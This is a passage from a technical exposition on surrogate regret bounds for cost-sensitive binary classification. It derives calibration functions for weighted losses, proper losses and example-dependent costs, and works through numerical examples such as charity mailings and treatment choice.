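We could repeat the five steps for every cost parameter, but the weighting argument of the previous section makes this unnecessary. Let L_α be a loss L with weight 1−α on positive examples and α on negative ones. Its conditional risk at η is w(η) times that of L at ϑ(η), where w(η) = (1−α)η + α(1−η) and ϑ(η) = (1−α)η/w(η), and the same scores are wrong in both problems. Since w(η) is positive and does not depend on t, it multiplies the minimum over all scores and the minimum over wrong scores alike. Subtracting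 one from the other yields the transfer identity,

H_α(η) = w(η)·H(ϑ(η)),

where H_α belongs to L_α at cost parameter α and H to L at equal costs. Scott proved it for arbitrary losses, extending an observation by Steinwart about margin losses.

### A closed form for weighted margin losses

For a margin loss, H(ϑ) = ψ₀(|2ϑ − 1|), and |2ϑ − 1| is |η − α|/w(η). The transfer identity becomes

H_α(η) = w(η)·ψ₀(|η − α|/w(η)).

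Step 5 compares this expression at η = α + ε and η = α − ε. The distance |η − α| is ε at both, so the two candidates differ only in the weight. Since w(η) = α + (1−2α)η,

w(α + ε) = 2α(1−α) + (1−2α)ε,
w(α − ε) = 2α(1−α) − (1−2α)ε.

Suppose that ψ₀ is convex. We now show that the candidate with the larger weight always has the smaller H_α. Because ψ₀(0) = 0, convexity implies ψ₀(ru) ≤ rψ₀(u) for any r between 0 and 1. Let w₁ < w₂ be the two weights, and put r = w₁/w₂ and u = ε/w₁. Then ru = ε/w₂, and

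ψ₀(ε/w₂) ≤ (w₁/w₂)·ψ₀(ε/w₁).

Multiplying by w₂ gives w₂ψ₀(ε/w₂) ≤ w₁ψ₀(ε/w₁), as claimed.

For α below 1/2, the larger weight is at α + ε, and for α above 1/2 it is at α − ε. In either case this is the side of the threshold with more room, so the corresponding η exists for every possible ε. One formula therefore covers the whole range from 0 to the larger of α and 1−α:

ν(ε) = w·ψ₀(ε/w), with w = 2α(1−α) + |1−2α|ε.

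For α = 0.1, then, the worst case is always a wrongly negative decision.

The function ν is also convex. Take two values ε₁ and ε₂ with weights w₁ and w₂, and let ε = rε₁ + (1−r)ε₂ for some r between 0 and 1. The weight depends linearly on ε, so w = rw₁ + (1−r)w₂. We can then write

ε/w = (rw₁/w)·(ε₁/w₁) + ((1−r)w₂/w)·(ε₂/w₂),

a weighted average whose weights add up to 1. Applying the convexity of ψ₀ and multiplying by w gives

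wψ₀(ε/w) ≤ r·w₁ψ₀(ε₁/w₁) + (1−r)·w₂ψ₀(ε₂/w₂),

which is the definition of convexity for ν. So ψ and ν are the same for these losses, and the formula applies directly to population averages. The proof relies on the symmetry of margin losses. The uneven hinge loss lacks it, and its ν can fail to be convex.

| Cost-weighted loss | ν(ε), with w = 2α(1−α) + \|1−2α\|ε |
|---|---|
| Hinge | ε |
| Squared | ε²/w |
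| Exponential | w − √(w² − ε²) |
| Logistic | ½[(w+ε) ln(1 + ε/w) + (w−ε) ln(1 − ε/w)] |

The first two rows agree with *Surrogate Loss Functions*, which gives them for α up to 1/2. Of the four losses, only the hinge loss has a calibration function that does not depend on α.

The argument requires ψ₀ to be convex, but not the loss itself. For example, a table in Wang (2026), *A General Theory of Outcome Weighted Learning for Individualized Treatment Rules*, gives ψ₀(v) = v for the sigmoid-shaped loss 1 − tanh(t), which is not convex. The weighted version of this loss therefore has ν(ε) = ε, like the hinge loss. Wang's own functions, for choosing between medical treatments with variable rewards, have the same form, but with a fixed upper limit in place of w.

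### The running example

With α = 0.1, the weight is w = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.8ε = 0.18 + 0.8ε, and the squared loss has

ν(ε) = ε²/(0.18 + 0.8ε).

We can check this at η = 0.3, where ε = 0.2 and the formula gives 0.04/0.34 ≈ 0.118. The conditional risk is 0.27(1−t)² + 0.07(1+t)². It equals 0.34 at t = 0 and has a minimum of about 0.222 at t ≈ 0.59, so the difference is about 0.118, which matches the formula.

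We can also check the choice of branch at ε = 0.05. The candidates are η = 0.15, with weight 0.22, and η = 0.05, with weight 0.14. They give 0.0025/0.22 ≈ 0.0114 and 0.0025/0.14 ≈ 0.0179, so the smaller value does come from α + ε.

Now suppose that a trained model has an excess surrogate risk of 0.01. The largest excess cost compatible with this solves ε² = 0.01 × (0.18 + 0.8ε), or

ε² − 0.008ε − 0.0018 = 0.

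The positive solution is (0.008 + √0.007264)/2 ≈ 0.0466, so the excess cost is at most about 0.047. If the original costs were 90 euros for a miss and 10 euros for a false alarm, the bound is about 4.70 euros per case.

When the excess surrogate risk is 0.01, no bound on the excess cost below 0.0466 is valid for every population. If every input has η = 0.1466 and the model gives each one a score of zero, it predicts negative for all of them, although predicting positive would have a lower expected cost. The excess surrogate risk is then 0.01 and the excess cost is 0.0466.

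The bound can be loose for a particular population. In the three-group population, predicting positive for everyone is wrong for the half with η = 0.02 and has an excess cost of 0.04, which is below the limit of 0.047, so the bound does not exclude it. But H_α(0.02) = 0.08²/0.116 ≈ 0.055, so this mistake on half the population requires an excess surrogate risk of at least 0.028. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 therefore rules it out, but showing this requires knowing the distribution of η. The same excess does not rule out the classifier tuned for accuracy, which is wrong only on the 30% of inputs with η = 0.15, because that mistake can occur with an excess surrogate risk as low as 0.3 × 0.0114 ≈ 0.0034.

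For the logistic loss, we have to solve ν(ε) = 0.01 numerically. The function is increasing, so a few trial values are enough:

| ε | w | ν(ε), weighted logistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.060 | 0.2280 | 0.00799 |
| 0.070 | 0.2360 | 0.01054 |
| 0.068 | 0.2344 | 0.01001 |

The excess cost is at most about 0.068. The inequality ψ₀(v) ≥ v²/2 gives almost the same bound without trial and error. It implies ν(ε) ≥ ε²/(2w), and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives 0.0685. The bound is also about 0.068 for the exponential loss, and it is 0.01 for the hinge loss.

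### Thresholding a Brier-score estimate

The other correct way to make cost-sensitive decisions is to estimate the probability of a positive label with an unweighted loss and compare the estimate with α. The Brier score, a common loss for such estimates, is (1−p)² when the label is positive and p² when it is negative, where p is the estimated probability.

The five steps are short here. The conditional risk is η(1−p)² + (1−η)p² = p² − 2ηp + η. Its minimum, at p = η, is η(1−η), and the excess at any other estimate is (p − η)². A decision is wrong when p and η are on opposite sides of α, which means that p is at least as far from η as α is. The excess is therefore at least (η − α)² = ε², with the smallest value at p = α. Both branches agree, and

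ν(ε) = ε² for every α.

This function is convex, so the excess cost is at most the square root of the excess Brier score. An excess Brier score of 0.01 guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.1, whatever the costs are.

Suppose a poor model assigns the overall frequency of positives, 0.175, to every input in the three-group population. Its excess Brier score is the variance of η, about 0.048, so the bound on the excess cost is 0.22. At α = 0.1, the model predicts positive for every input, and its actual excess cost is 0.04.

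The Brier score is a proper loss, meaning a loss for probability estimates whose conditional risk is lowest at the true probability. *Surrogate Regret Bounds for Proper Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) derives a bound for all proper losses. Let G(η) be the lowest conditional risk when the true probability is η. If we draw the tangent to the graph of G at α, its height above the graph at η is the smallest excess conditional risk possible with a wrong decision at η. For the Brier score, G(η) = η − η², and the height at α ± ε is ε² on both sides.

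When the two heights differ, the smaller one is the safe choice, but the theorem as printed takes the larger. For example, under the log loss (−ln p for a positive and −ln(1−p) for a negative) with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the heights are 0.0122 at η = 0.15 and 0.0167 at η = 0.05. If η = 0.15 everywhere and every estimate is 0.1, the excess cost is 0.05 but the excess log loss is only 0.0122, so 0.0167 is not a valid lower bound.

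Reid and Williamson also explain why one probability estimate can serve every α. The excess Brier score is twice the average excess cost over all thresholds between 0 and 1. If the estimate is 0.1 where η = 0.15, the decision is wrong at every threshold c between these values, with an excess cost of 0.15 − c. Integrating this excess cost over those thresholds and doubling the result gives 0.05² = 0.0025, which is ν(0.05). For the log loss, the weight at threshold c is 1/(c(1−c)) instead of 2, so mistakes at thresholds near 0 or 1 count for more. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices* (2025) credits Shuford and colleagues with formalising the link between such scores and expected regret.

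*Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2015) gives a bound that holds for all costs and applies to many proper losses. These losses, called strongly proper, have a conditional excess of at least (λ/2)(p − η)² for some constant λ > 0. By the argument just used for the Brier score, the excess cost is then at most √(2/λ) times the square root of the excess surrogate risk. For the log loss, λ = 4, so an excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.071 for every α. Computing ν for α = 0.1 alone lowers this bound to 0.045.

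A strictly proper loss has the true probability as its only minimiser. *Proper losses regret at least 1/2-order* (2024) proved that no such loss gives an asymptotically faster rate, in a general bound on the error of the probability estimates, than the square-root rate of strongly proper losses.

### Why the constants are not comparable

Multiplying a loss by 4 multiplies ν by 4 and leaves the best predictor unchanged. The squared loss and the Brier score are related in this way. With t = 2p − 1, the squared loss (1 − yt)² is 4(1 − p)² for a positive and 4p² for a negative, four times the Brier score in both cases. An excess of 0.01 guarantees an excess cost of at most 0.05 for the squared loss and 0.1 for the Brier score. But a model with an excess Brier score of 0.01 has an excess squared loss of 0.04, so both bounds on its excess cost are 0.1.

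The following table shows how much the scales differ for α = 0.1. The second column gives the smallest surrogate excess possible for a negative prediction at η = 0.15, a mistake with an excess cost of 0.05. The third gives the largest excess cost possible when the surrogate excess is 0.01.

| Loss and cut-off | Surrogate excess for a mistake costing 0.05 | Excess cost at surrogate excess 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
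| Weighted hinge, score 0 | 0.0500 | 0.010 |
| Weighted squared, score 0 | 0.0114 | 0.047 |
| Weighted exponential, score 0 | 0.0058 | 0.068 |
| Weighted logistic, score 0 | 0.0057 | 0.068 |
| Log loss, probability 0.1 | 0.0122 | 0.045 |
| Squared, score −0.8 | 0.0100 | 0.050 |
| Brier score, probability 0.1 | 0.0025 | 0.100 |

The losses are on different scales, so the last column doesn't rank them. The log loss seems to give a better guarantee than the Brier score, but at η = 0.15 an estimate of 0.1 has nearly five times as much excess log loss as excess Brier score. To compare two trained models, one has to insert each model's excess surrogate risk, measured in its own loss, into the function for that loss.

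Software can change the scale of the loss without the user noticing. The formulas for weighted losses assume weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Someone who trains with weights of 9 and 1 gets the same classifier but a loss ten times as large, and must divide the excess by 10 before applying the formulas. For a measured excess squared loss of 0.1, the correct limit on the excess cost is 0.047, but skipping the division gives 0.18. The base of the logarithm also changes the scale. An excess logistic loss of 0.01 in bits (logarithms to base 2) is 0.0069 in natural logarithms, which lowers the limit from 0.068 to about 0.055.

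## From a bound at each input to a bound on average risk

At a single input, a decision that costs ε more than necessary has a conditional surrogate risk at least ν(ε) above the minimum. But we judge a trained model by its averages over the population, and the same bound need not hold for those averages. The discontinuous loss of Bartlett and colleagues is an example with equal costs. When the costs are unequal, the bound can fail for averages even if the loss is convex.

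### A convex loss for which ν fails on average

Let α = 0.2, so a miss costs 0.8 and a false alarm costs 0.2. We use the uneven hinge loss with γ = 4 and β = 1/4. Weighted by these costs, the loss is 0.8·max(0, 1−t) on a positive example and 0.05·max(0, 1+4t) on a negative one. Its slopes at t = 0 are −0.8 and 0.2, so it passes the derivative test for α = 0.2.

Scott calculated H for this family. Here H(η) is η − 0.2 above the threshold and (0.2 − η)/4 below it. The minimum surrogate excess for a wrongly positive decision is therefore a quarter of that for a wrongly negative one with the same excess cost. For ε up to 0.2, both mistakes are possible and ν takes the smaller value, ε/4. A wrongly positive decision can't have an excess cost above 0.2, so for larger ε only wrongly negative decisions are possible and ν(ε) = ε. At ε = 0.2, ν jumps from 0.05 to 0.2.

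Suppose half of the inputs are certain to be negative and the other half positive. A model misclassifies all of them, with scores just on the wrong side of zero.

| Inputs | Score | Excess cost | Excess surrogate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half, with η = 0 | just above 0 | 0.2 | just above 0.05 |
| Half, with η = 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.5 | just above 0.425 |

If ν were a valid bound for averages, the average surrogate excess would have to be at least ν(0.5) = 0.5, but it is only about 0.425. Inverting ν would give an upper bound of about 0.425 on the excess cost, which is actually 0.5.

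The biconjugate ψ corrects this. The string under the graph of ν touches it at the origin, at (0.2, 0.05) and at (0.8, 0.8). The slope of the second stretch is (0.8 − 0.05)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 5/4, so

ψ(ε) = ε/4 for ε up to 0.2, and
ψ(ε) = 0.05 + (5/4)(ε − 0.2) for ε from 0.2 to 0.8.

At 0.5 this gives 0.05 + 0.375 = 0.425, exactly the value that the average surrogate excess approaches as the scores move towards zero.

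One sentence in Scott's preprint describes the biconjugate as the largest lower semicontinuous function below ν, omitting the word "convex". (A lower semicontinuous function can jump, but its value at the jump must be the lower one.) The function ν is already lower semicontinuous, so on a literal reading ψ would equal ν and the example would contradict the theorem. The formula after that sentence uses the convex hull and is correct.

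### The population bound and its proof

Scott's theorem holds for any nonnegative loss L, any α between 0 and 1, any measurable f and any distribution:

ψ(R(f) − R∗) ≤ R_L(f) − R_L∗.

The loss need not be convex or even calibrated, although without calibration the bound says little.

Let D(x) be the excess cost at the input x, which is |η(x) − α| if the decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let D_L(x) = C_L(η(x), f(x)) − C_L∗(η(x)) be the conditional surrogate excess. We first show that ν(D(x)) ≤ D_L(x) at every input x.

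If the decision is right, D(x) = 0, so we need ν(0). At η = α, the restriction to wrong scores, t(η − α) ≤ 0, excludes no scores. The two minima in the definition of H are therefore equal, so H(α) = 0 and ν(0) = 0. The inequality holds because D_L(x) is never negative. If ν(0) were positive, the inequality would fail wherever the model made the right decision with the best possible score.

If the decision is wrong, D(x) = |η(x) − α|. Two inequalities then give the result:

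- ν(D(x)) ≤ H(η(x)), because ν takes the smaller value of H among the probabilities at this distance from α.
- H(η(x)) ≤ D_L(x), because f(x) is one of the wrong scores over which H takes the lowest risk.

It remains to average over the population:

ψ(R(f) − R∗) = ψ(E[D(X)])
≤ E[ψ(D(X))]
≤ E[ν(D(X))]
≤ E[D_L(X)]
= R_L(f) − R_L∗.

The first line uses the exact formula for the excess risk from the first section. The second is Jensen's inequality, which says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. It holds because some line touches the graph of ψ at the average and never goes above the graph. The line's average height is its height at the point of contact, so the average of ψ is at least that height. The third line holds because ψ ≤ ν everywhere, and the fourth uses the inequality just proved at each input.

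The last line requires R_L∗ to equal the average of the conditional minima. *Surrogate Loss Functions* proves this by choosing a measurable function whose score at each input has conditional risk within 1/n of the minimum, then letting n go to infinity.

The bound can lose precision at the step that uses Jensen's inequality. For the weighted squared loss with α = 0.1, the classifier tuned for accuracy in the three-group population has an excess cost of 0.015, and ψ(0.015) ≈ 0.0012. But E[ψ(D(X))] is 0.0034, as calculated in the previous section, which is nearly three times as much. The gap arises because the bound must also hold when the same total cost is spread evenly over all inputs, which would require less surrogate excess. For the ordinary weighted hinge loss, ψ is a straight line through the origin, so this step loses nothing.

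### A convex loss and a convex calibration function

If the loss is convex and calibrated, H is convex in η, and we can compute the lowest risk over the wrong scores by setting the score to zero. Jensen's inequality needs a convex function of ε. Even if the loss is convex, ν may not be, because it is the smaller of H(α+ε) and H(α−ε), and the minimum of two convex functions need not be convex.

For the uneven hinge loss, Scott found that the two branches make ν jump exactly when (α − 1/2)(γ − 1) is negative. In the running example, where α = 0.1, ν jumps for any γ above 1. With γ = 3, it jumps from 0.033 to 0.1 at ε = 0.1. With γ below 1, ν(ε) = ε. Scott's plots show similar jumps for the uneven squared loss. For convex margin losses with equal costs, the two branches are the same, so ν is already convex. Cost-weighted versions of those losses also avoid the problem, as the previous section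 proved.

For convex calibrated losses, replacing ν by ψ weakens the bound by at most a factor of two. Each branch is convex and starts at zero, so dividing it by ε gives a function that never decreases as ε grows. The smaller of the two quotients never decreases either, and when one branch runs out, the minimum can only rise. So ν(u)/u is nondecreasing in u, and its integral from 0 to ε,

G(ε) = ∫₀^ε ν(u)/u du,

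is a convex function of ε. The integrand is never more than ν(ε)/ε, so G(ε) ≤ ν(ε). Being convex and below ν, G is also below ψ. The part of the integral from ε/2 to ε alone is at least (ε/2) × ν(ε/2)/(ε/2), and therefore

ψ(ε) ≥ G(ε) ≥ ν(ε/2).

An excess surrogate risk below ν(ε) thus guarantees an average excess cost below 2ε, compared with ε at a single input.

Conversely, a loss that is not convex can have a convex calibration function, as the sigmoid-shaped loss 1 − tanh(t) in the previous section does. Bartlett and colleagues derive that function from the conditional risk, which for equal costs is

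1 + (1 − 2η)·tanh(t).

For η above 1/2, the risk falls towards 2(1−η) as the score grows. Among scores at or below zero, the lowest risk is 1, at zero. The difference is 2η − 1, which is linear in η. For the uneven sigmoid loss from the section on calibration, the wrong score with the lowest risk switches from zero to arbitrarily large positive scores at η = 1/3. H bends downwards there, so even H is not convex.

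A convex loss is a disadvantage in some problems. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds* gives a sufficient condition for minimizing a margin loss φ to lead to the lowest possible error when an adversary may alter inputs slightly. The condition is that the average of φ(v) and φ(−v) is below φ(0) for some v. No convex loss meets it, because convexity keeps that average at or above φ(0), but a sigmoid loss shifted along the score axis does.

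### When the bound can be inverted

To get an upper bound on the excess cost, we have to invert ψ. Scott proved that ψ is invertible exactly when L is α-calibrated. Let B be the larger of α and 1−α, which is the highest excess cost possible at any input. Both ν and ψ are defined on the interval from 0 to B.

For any loss, ψ has three properties. It is nonnegative, because ν is nonnegative and so the zero function is a convex function below ν. It is zero at 0, because 0 ≤ ψ(0) ≤ ν(0) = 0. It is nondecreasing, because it is convex and has its minimum at 0.

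Suppose first that ψ is invertible. Then ψ is zero only at ε = 0, so ψ(ε) > 0 for every ε > 0. Since ν ≥ ψ, ν(ε) > 0 as well. Both H(α+ε) and H(α−ε), where they exist, are at least ν(ε). So H(η) > 0 whenever η ≠ α, which is the definition of α-calibration.

Now suppose that L is α-calibrated, so that ν(ε) > 0 for every ε > 0. We need to show that ψ(ε) > 0 for every ε > 0 as well. Scott shows that H is continuous on each side of α, so away from zero ν can jump only where one branch ends, and there it jumps upwards. Hence ν attains a minimum on any closed interval. Fix ε > 0 and let m be the minimum of ν between ε/2 and B, which is positive. The function that is zero up to ε/2 and then rises linearly to m at B is convex, never exceeds ν, and is positive at ε. Since ψ is the largest closed convex function that never exceeds ν, ψ(ε) is positive too.

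For 0 < a < b, convexity and ψ(0) = 0 then give

ψ(a) ≤ (a/b)·ψ(b) < ψ(b),

so ψ is strictly increasing. It is also continuous, because a finite closed convex function on a closed interval has no jumps. Hence it has an inverse, and

R(f) − R∗ ≤ ψ⁻¹(R_L(f) − R_L∗).

If the excess surrogate risk is larger than ψ(B), the inverse is undefined there, and we use the trivial bound B.

The inverse is zero at zero, increasing, and concave, since reflecting an increasing convex curve across the diagonal makes it concave. Halving the excess surrogate risk therefore lowers the bound by at most half. For the uneven hinge loss with γ = 4 and α = 0.2, the excess cost is at most 4u when the excess surrogate risk u is at most 0.05, and at most 0.16 + 0.8u when u is between 0.05 and 0.8.

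The proof relies on the excess cost being bounded above. On the interval from 0 to B, the largest convex function below √ε is the straight line ε/√B. This line flattens as B grows, and on an unbounded interval the largest such function is zero everywhere. Wang constructs the same kind of biconjugate for choosing treatments with variable rewards, but assumes positivity separately.

When ψ is not invertible, the bound can still limit the excess cost. For example, the plain logistic loss is calibrated for the wrong costs when α = 0.1. It has H(η) = 0 for every η from 0.1 to 0.5, so ψ(ε) = 0 for ε up to 0.4 and is positive after that. Even if the excess surrogate risk is zero, the bound guarantees only that the excess cost is at most 0.4. A perfectly trained model comes close to this limit when every input has η just below 0.5.

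For a calibrated loss, the bound also gives consistency. If a training method's excess surrogate risk tends to zero in probability over the random training sample as the sample grows, so does its excess cost. For any ε > 0, the excess cost can be ε or more only if the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(ε), a fixed positive number. The probability that the excess cost is at least ε is therefore no larger than the probability that the excess surrogate risk is at least ψ(ε), which tends to zero.

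### Steinwart's route to the same function

Steinwart's theory starts from a slightly different function. Where ν considers mistakes that cost exactly ε, this function considers all mistakes that cost at least ε:

μ(ε) = the infimum of ν(ε′) over all ε′ from ε to B.

For continuous losses, μ(ε) is the largest tolerance such that a conditional surrogate excess below it guarantees an excess cost below ε at every input, whatever the value of η. This is a quantitative version of the uniform calibration described earlier. Scott (2011), in *Surrogate Losses and Regret Bounds for Cost-Sensitive Classification with Example-Dependent Costs*, builds a population bound directly from such an infimum. The proof is the same as the one above, because μ is never greater than ν.

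It may seem that starting from a smaller function must give a weaker bound, but μ and ν have the same biconjugate. One direction is immediate. Since μ ≤ ν, any convex function below μ is also below ν, so μ∗∗ ≤ ψ. For the other direction, take any ε′ ≥ ε. Since ψ never decreases and lies below ν,

ψ(ε) ≤ ψ(ε′) ≤ ν(ε′).

This holds for every such ε′, so ψ(ε) is at most the infimum, μ(ε). Hence ψ is a closed convex function below μ, so it cannot exceed the largest such function, μ∗∗.

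The functions ν and μ differ only if ν decreases somewhere. For convex calibrated losses, ν never decreases, so the two are the same. They differ for an artificial margin loss that equals 0 at a margin of 1, 2 at −1, 1 at −2 and 5 everywhere else. With equal costs and mistakes measured by the increase v in the error rate, ν rises as 2v to a peak of 4/3 at v = 2/3, then falls as 2 − v to 1 at v = 1. The function μ rises as 2v until it reaches 1 at v = 1/2, and stays there. The largest convex function lying on or below either graph is the straight line from the origin to (1, 1), so both functions give ψ(v) = v.

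### Why no larger function works

Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for margin losses and equal costs, ψ cannot be improved without further assumptions. If there are at least two possible inputs, then for any excess error rate between 0 and 1 and any δ > 0, there is a distribution and a function f with exactly that excess error rate and an excess surrogate risk within δ of ψ at that rate. So no function that satisfies the inequality for all f and all distributions can exceed ψ at any point.

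The proof again uses the string, each point of which either touches the graph of ν or lies on a straight stretch between two points that do. In the second case, we assign one input to each of those two points and choose the proportions that give the required average excess cost. At both inputs, we give the model a wrong score with the lowest possible surrogate risk. The uneven hinge example uses this construction. To reach an average excess cost of 0.35 instead of 0.5, we make a quarter of the inputs certainly positive and the rest certainly negative. The average surrogate excess then approaches 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.2375, which is ψ(0.35).

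This construction works for any α as long as the loss is continuous at zero. Without continuity it can fail, for example when the surrogate is the misclassification cost itself. In that case, H(η) = 0 for η < α because a score of zero counts as wrong in H, so ψ is zero at least up to ε = α, even though the two excess risks are equal. Bartlett and colleagues don't need to assume continuity because, with equal costs and a margin loss, they can give both inputs a probability of at least 1/2, so that a score of zero leads to a wrong decision whenever the choice matters.

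ψ is the optimal bound in the worst case over all populations. If all inputs have the same η and the loss is convex and calibrated, the larger function ν is also a valid bound. When the model is wrong on a share p of inputs and each mistake costs d, the excess cost is pd and the excess surrogate risk is at least pν(d). This is at least ν(pd), because ν(u)/u never decreases. Excess risk can also be measured relative to a restricted class of models instead of all measurable functions. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives bounds for such classes, including linear models and neural networks with one hidden layer. These bounds are tight under a convexity assumption and include the earlier bounds as special cases.

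### Why there is no converse

A small excess surrogate risk guarantees a small excess cost, but the reverse is false. This is because the cost depends only on the score's sign, while the surrogate risk also depends on the score's size.

In the earlier population, every input has η = 0.3, with α = 0.1 and the ordinary weighted hinge loss. Every positive score leads to the right decision, so its excess cost is zero. The surrogate risk is 0.14 at the best score, t = 1, but 0.338 at t = 0.01 and 3.57 at t = 50, and it grows without limit as the score increases further. So no finite function of the excess cost can bound the excess surrogate risk from above for all models.

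For the same reason, the model with the lower surrogate risk does not always have the lower cost. In the three-group population, suppose model A makes the right decision in every group, with scores of 0.01 and −0.01. When a score t has the correct sign and lies between −1 and 1, the conditional surrogate excess is |η − α|·(1 − |t|). The average of |η − α| is 0.155, so A's excess surrogate risk is 0.99 × 0.155 ≈ 0.153, and its excess cost is zero. Model B has the best scores, −1 and 1, in the groups with η = 0.02 and η = 0.6, but it scores the middle group −0.01, where the right prediction is positive. Its excess surrogate risk is 0.3 × 0.05 × 1.01 ≈ 0.015, and its excess cost is 0.015.

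The bound holds for both models, limiting the excess cost to 0.153 for model A and just over 0.015 for model B. But choosing the model with the lower surrogate risk would mean choosing model B, whose decisions have the higher cost.

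## Handling costs that differ from example to example

So far, a single number α has set the costs of both kinds of mistake for every input, which doesn't suit problems such as card fraud. Suppose instead that each case has its own cost C ≥ 0, which we incur if we predict its label Y wrongly. C can vary even among cases with the same input, and we don't know it when we predict.

Two averages describe the costs at an input x:

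m₁(x) = E[C·1{Y = 1} | X = x], the expected cost of predicting negative, and
m₋₁(x) = E[C·1{Y = −1} | X = x], the expected cost of predicting positive.

The sum of m₁ and m₋₁ is the total cost weight W(x). Every case has exactly one label, so W(x) is also the average of C at x. With fixed costs, m₁ = (1−α)η and m₋₁ = α(1−η), and W(x) is the weight w(η) from the earlier sections.

Predicting positive is right when m₁ > m₋₁, and a wrong decision costs |m₁ − m₋₁| more than the right one. Averaging over the population gives

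R(f) − R∗ = E[ |m₁(X) − m₋₁(X)| · 1{the decision at X is wrong} ].

### Two examples: charity mailings and treatment choice

Scott's 2011 paper on example-dependent costs illustrates them with the KDD Cup 1998, a data-mining competition. The data describe people whom a charity might ask for money and the amount Z each gave, which could be zero. Scott gives the cost of a mailing as $0.32. If Z is above $0.32, the correct label is positive and not mailing loses Z − 0.32. Otherwise the label is negative and mailing loses 0.32 − Z. The cost of an error is therefore C = |Z − 0.32|, and m₁ − m₋₁ is the expected donation minus $0.32.

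The following table gives these quantities for three invented people.

| Chance of giving | Gift, if any | m₁ (not mailing) | m₋₁ (mailing) | Right decision | Cost of a wrong decision | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $15 | 0.734 | 0.304 | mail | 0.43 | 1.04 |
| 2% | $10 | 0.194 | 0.314 | don't mail | 0.12 | 0.51 |
| 2% | $50 | 0.994 | 0.314 | mail | 0.68 | 1.31 |

The last two people are equally likely to donate, but the right decisions for them differ, so no single threshold on the probability of donating is correct for everyone.

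Scott also considers a charity that counts each correct decision as a gain of |Z − 0.32| and each mistake as a loss of the same size. The new risk is 2R(f) − E[C]. Because E[C] is the same for every classifier, the excess risk doubles and the best decisions stay the same.

The other example, the subject of Wang's theory, is the choice between two treatments. In a randomised trial, each patient receives treatment 1 or treatment −1 with a known probability π, which may depend on the patient's characteristics. The outcome R is nonnegative, and higher is better. Outcome weighted learning treats the treatment received as the label and R/π as the cost of disagreeing with it. The cost is therefore high when a rule rejects a treatment that a patient received and did well on.

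The treatment received can serve as the correct label, even though it may have been the worse one, because the weights correct for this on average. Let μ₁ and μ₋₁ be the expected outcomes at x under the two treatments. A patient receives treatment 1 with probability π, and the average weight of patients who receive it is μ₁/π, so m₁ = π × μ₁/π = μ₁. In the same way, m₋₁ = μ₋₁. The rule with the lowest expected cost therefore picks the treatment with the better expected outcome, and a wrong decision raises the expected cost by |μ₁ − μ₋₁|, the expected benefit that the patient loses.

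Suppose the expected outcomes are 6 and 5. A wrong decision costs 1, but W is 11. Adding 100 to every outcome raises W to 211, while the cost of a wrong decision is still 1.

### How the weights change the calibration function

To train a classifier, we multiply the surrogate loss of each example by its cost C. Let the surrogate be a margin loss calibrated for equal costs. Its conditional risk at x is then

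m₁L₁(t) + m₋₁L₋₁(t) = W·C_L(ϑ, t), with ϑ = m₁/W.

This is the weighting argument used earlier for a fixed α, with W in place of w(η). Since |2ϑ − 1| = |m₁ − m₋₁|/W, a wrong decision that costs ε at this input has a surrogate excess of at least

W·ψ₀(ε/W),

where ψ₀ is the equal-cost function, which we assume to be convex. If W is zero, both decisions are free and the input doesn't matter.

For the hinge loss, ψ₀(v) = v, so the weight cancels (W × ε/W = ε) and the calibration function is ε no matter how large or variable the costs are. Scott proved a version of this for every loss whose equal-cost gap H(η) is at least a constant multiple of |η − 1/2|. The result justifies a support vector machine with example-dependent costs that other researchers had already proposed.

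For the squared loss, ψ₀(v) = v², so the weight doesn't cancel. The lower bound is W × (ε/W)² = ε²/W, which weakens as W grows. In the treatment example, a wrong decision that costs 1 requires a surrogate excess of at least 1/11 ≈ 0.09 when W = 11, but only 1/211 ≈ 0.005 after we add 100 to every outcome.

Some losses that are not convex also have linear calibration functions. Wang gives conditions under which a bounded, nonincreasing loss φ has the function φ(0)·ε for any weights. One example is φ(v) = 1 − 1/(1 + e^(−v))², a bounded variant of the logistic loss. Write q = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and suppose that m₁ > m₋₁. The conditional risk is

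m₁(1 − q²) + m₋₁(1 − (1−q)²).

This is concave in q, so on any interval it is lowest at one of the ends. Over all scores, q runs from 0 to 1 and the lowest risk is m₋₁, in the limit q = 1. The wrong scores have q ≤ 1/2, and their lowest risk is the smaller of ¾(m₁ + m₋₁) and m₁. Subtracting m₋₁ and writing ε = m₁ − m₋₁ gives

the smaller of ¾ε + ½m₋₁ and ε,

which is never below ¾ε. Since φ(0) = 3/4, this agrees with Wang's formula. The drawback is that the loss is harder to minimise, and Wang's guarantees for training on a sample are also weaker for such losses.

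### When the total cost has no upper limit

Let K > 1, and suppose that every input has m₁ = (K+1)/2 and m₋₁ = (K−1)/2. A model that gives every input a score of zero predicts negative, which is the costlier prediction. Its excess cost is 1 for every K. With the squared loss, its conditional surrogate risk is K, and the minimum is K − 1/K, at a score of 1/K. The excess surrogate risk is therefore 1/K, which is 0.01 for K = 100 and 0.0001 for K = 10,000.

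No single calibration function can cover all these populations, because it would have to be at most 1/K at ε = 1 for every K, and so would be zero there. Yet the squared loss still has its best score on the correct side of zero in each of them. Wang proved that a loss leads to the right treatment choices under all such weights exactly when it is calibrated for equal costs, so a calibrated loss keeps this property even when no uniform bound exists.

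Whether a loss has this problem depends on the slope of ψ₀ at zero. As W grows, W·ψ₀(ε/W) falls towards ε times that slope. If the slope is zero, as it is for the squared, exponential and logistic losses, the lower bound falls towards zero. If the slope is k > 0, convexity implies ψ₀(v) ≥ kv, so the lower bound is at least kε for any weights.

Changing the currency does not cause the problem, because it multiplies W and both excess risks by the same factor. The problem arises when both decisions have high expected costs and the difference between them is small. In symbols,

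W = |m₁ − m₋₁| + 2·min(m₁, m₋₁),

and the second term is twice the cost that even the best decision can't avoid.

### Assuming that costs rarely take extreme values

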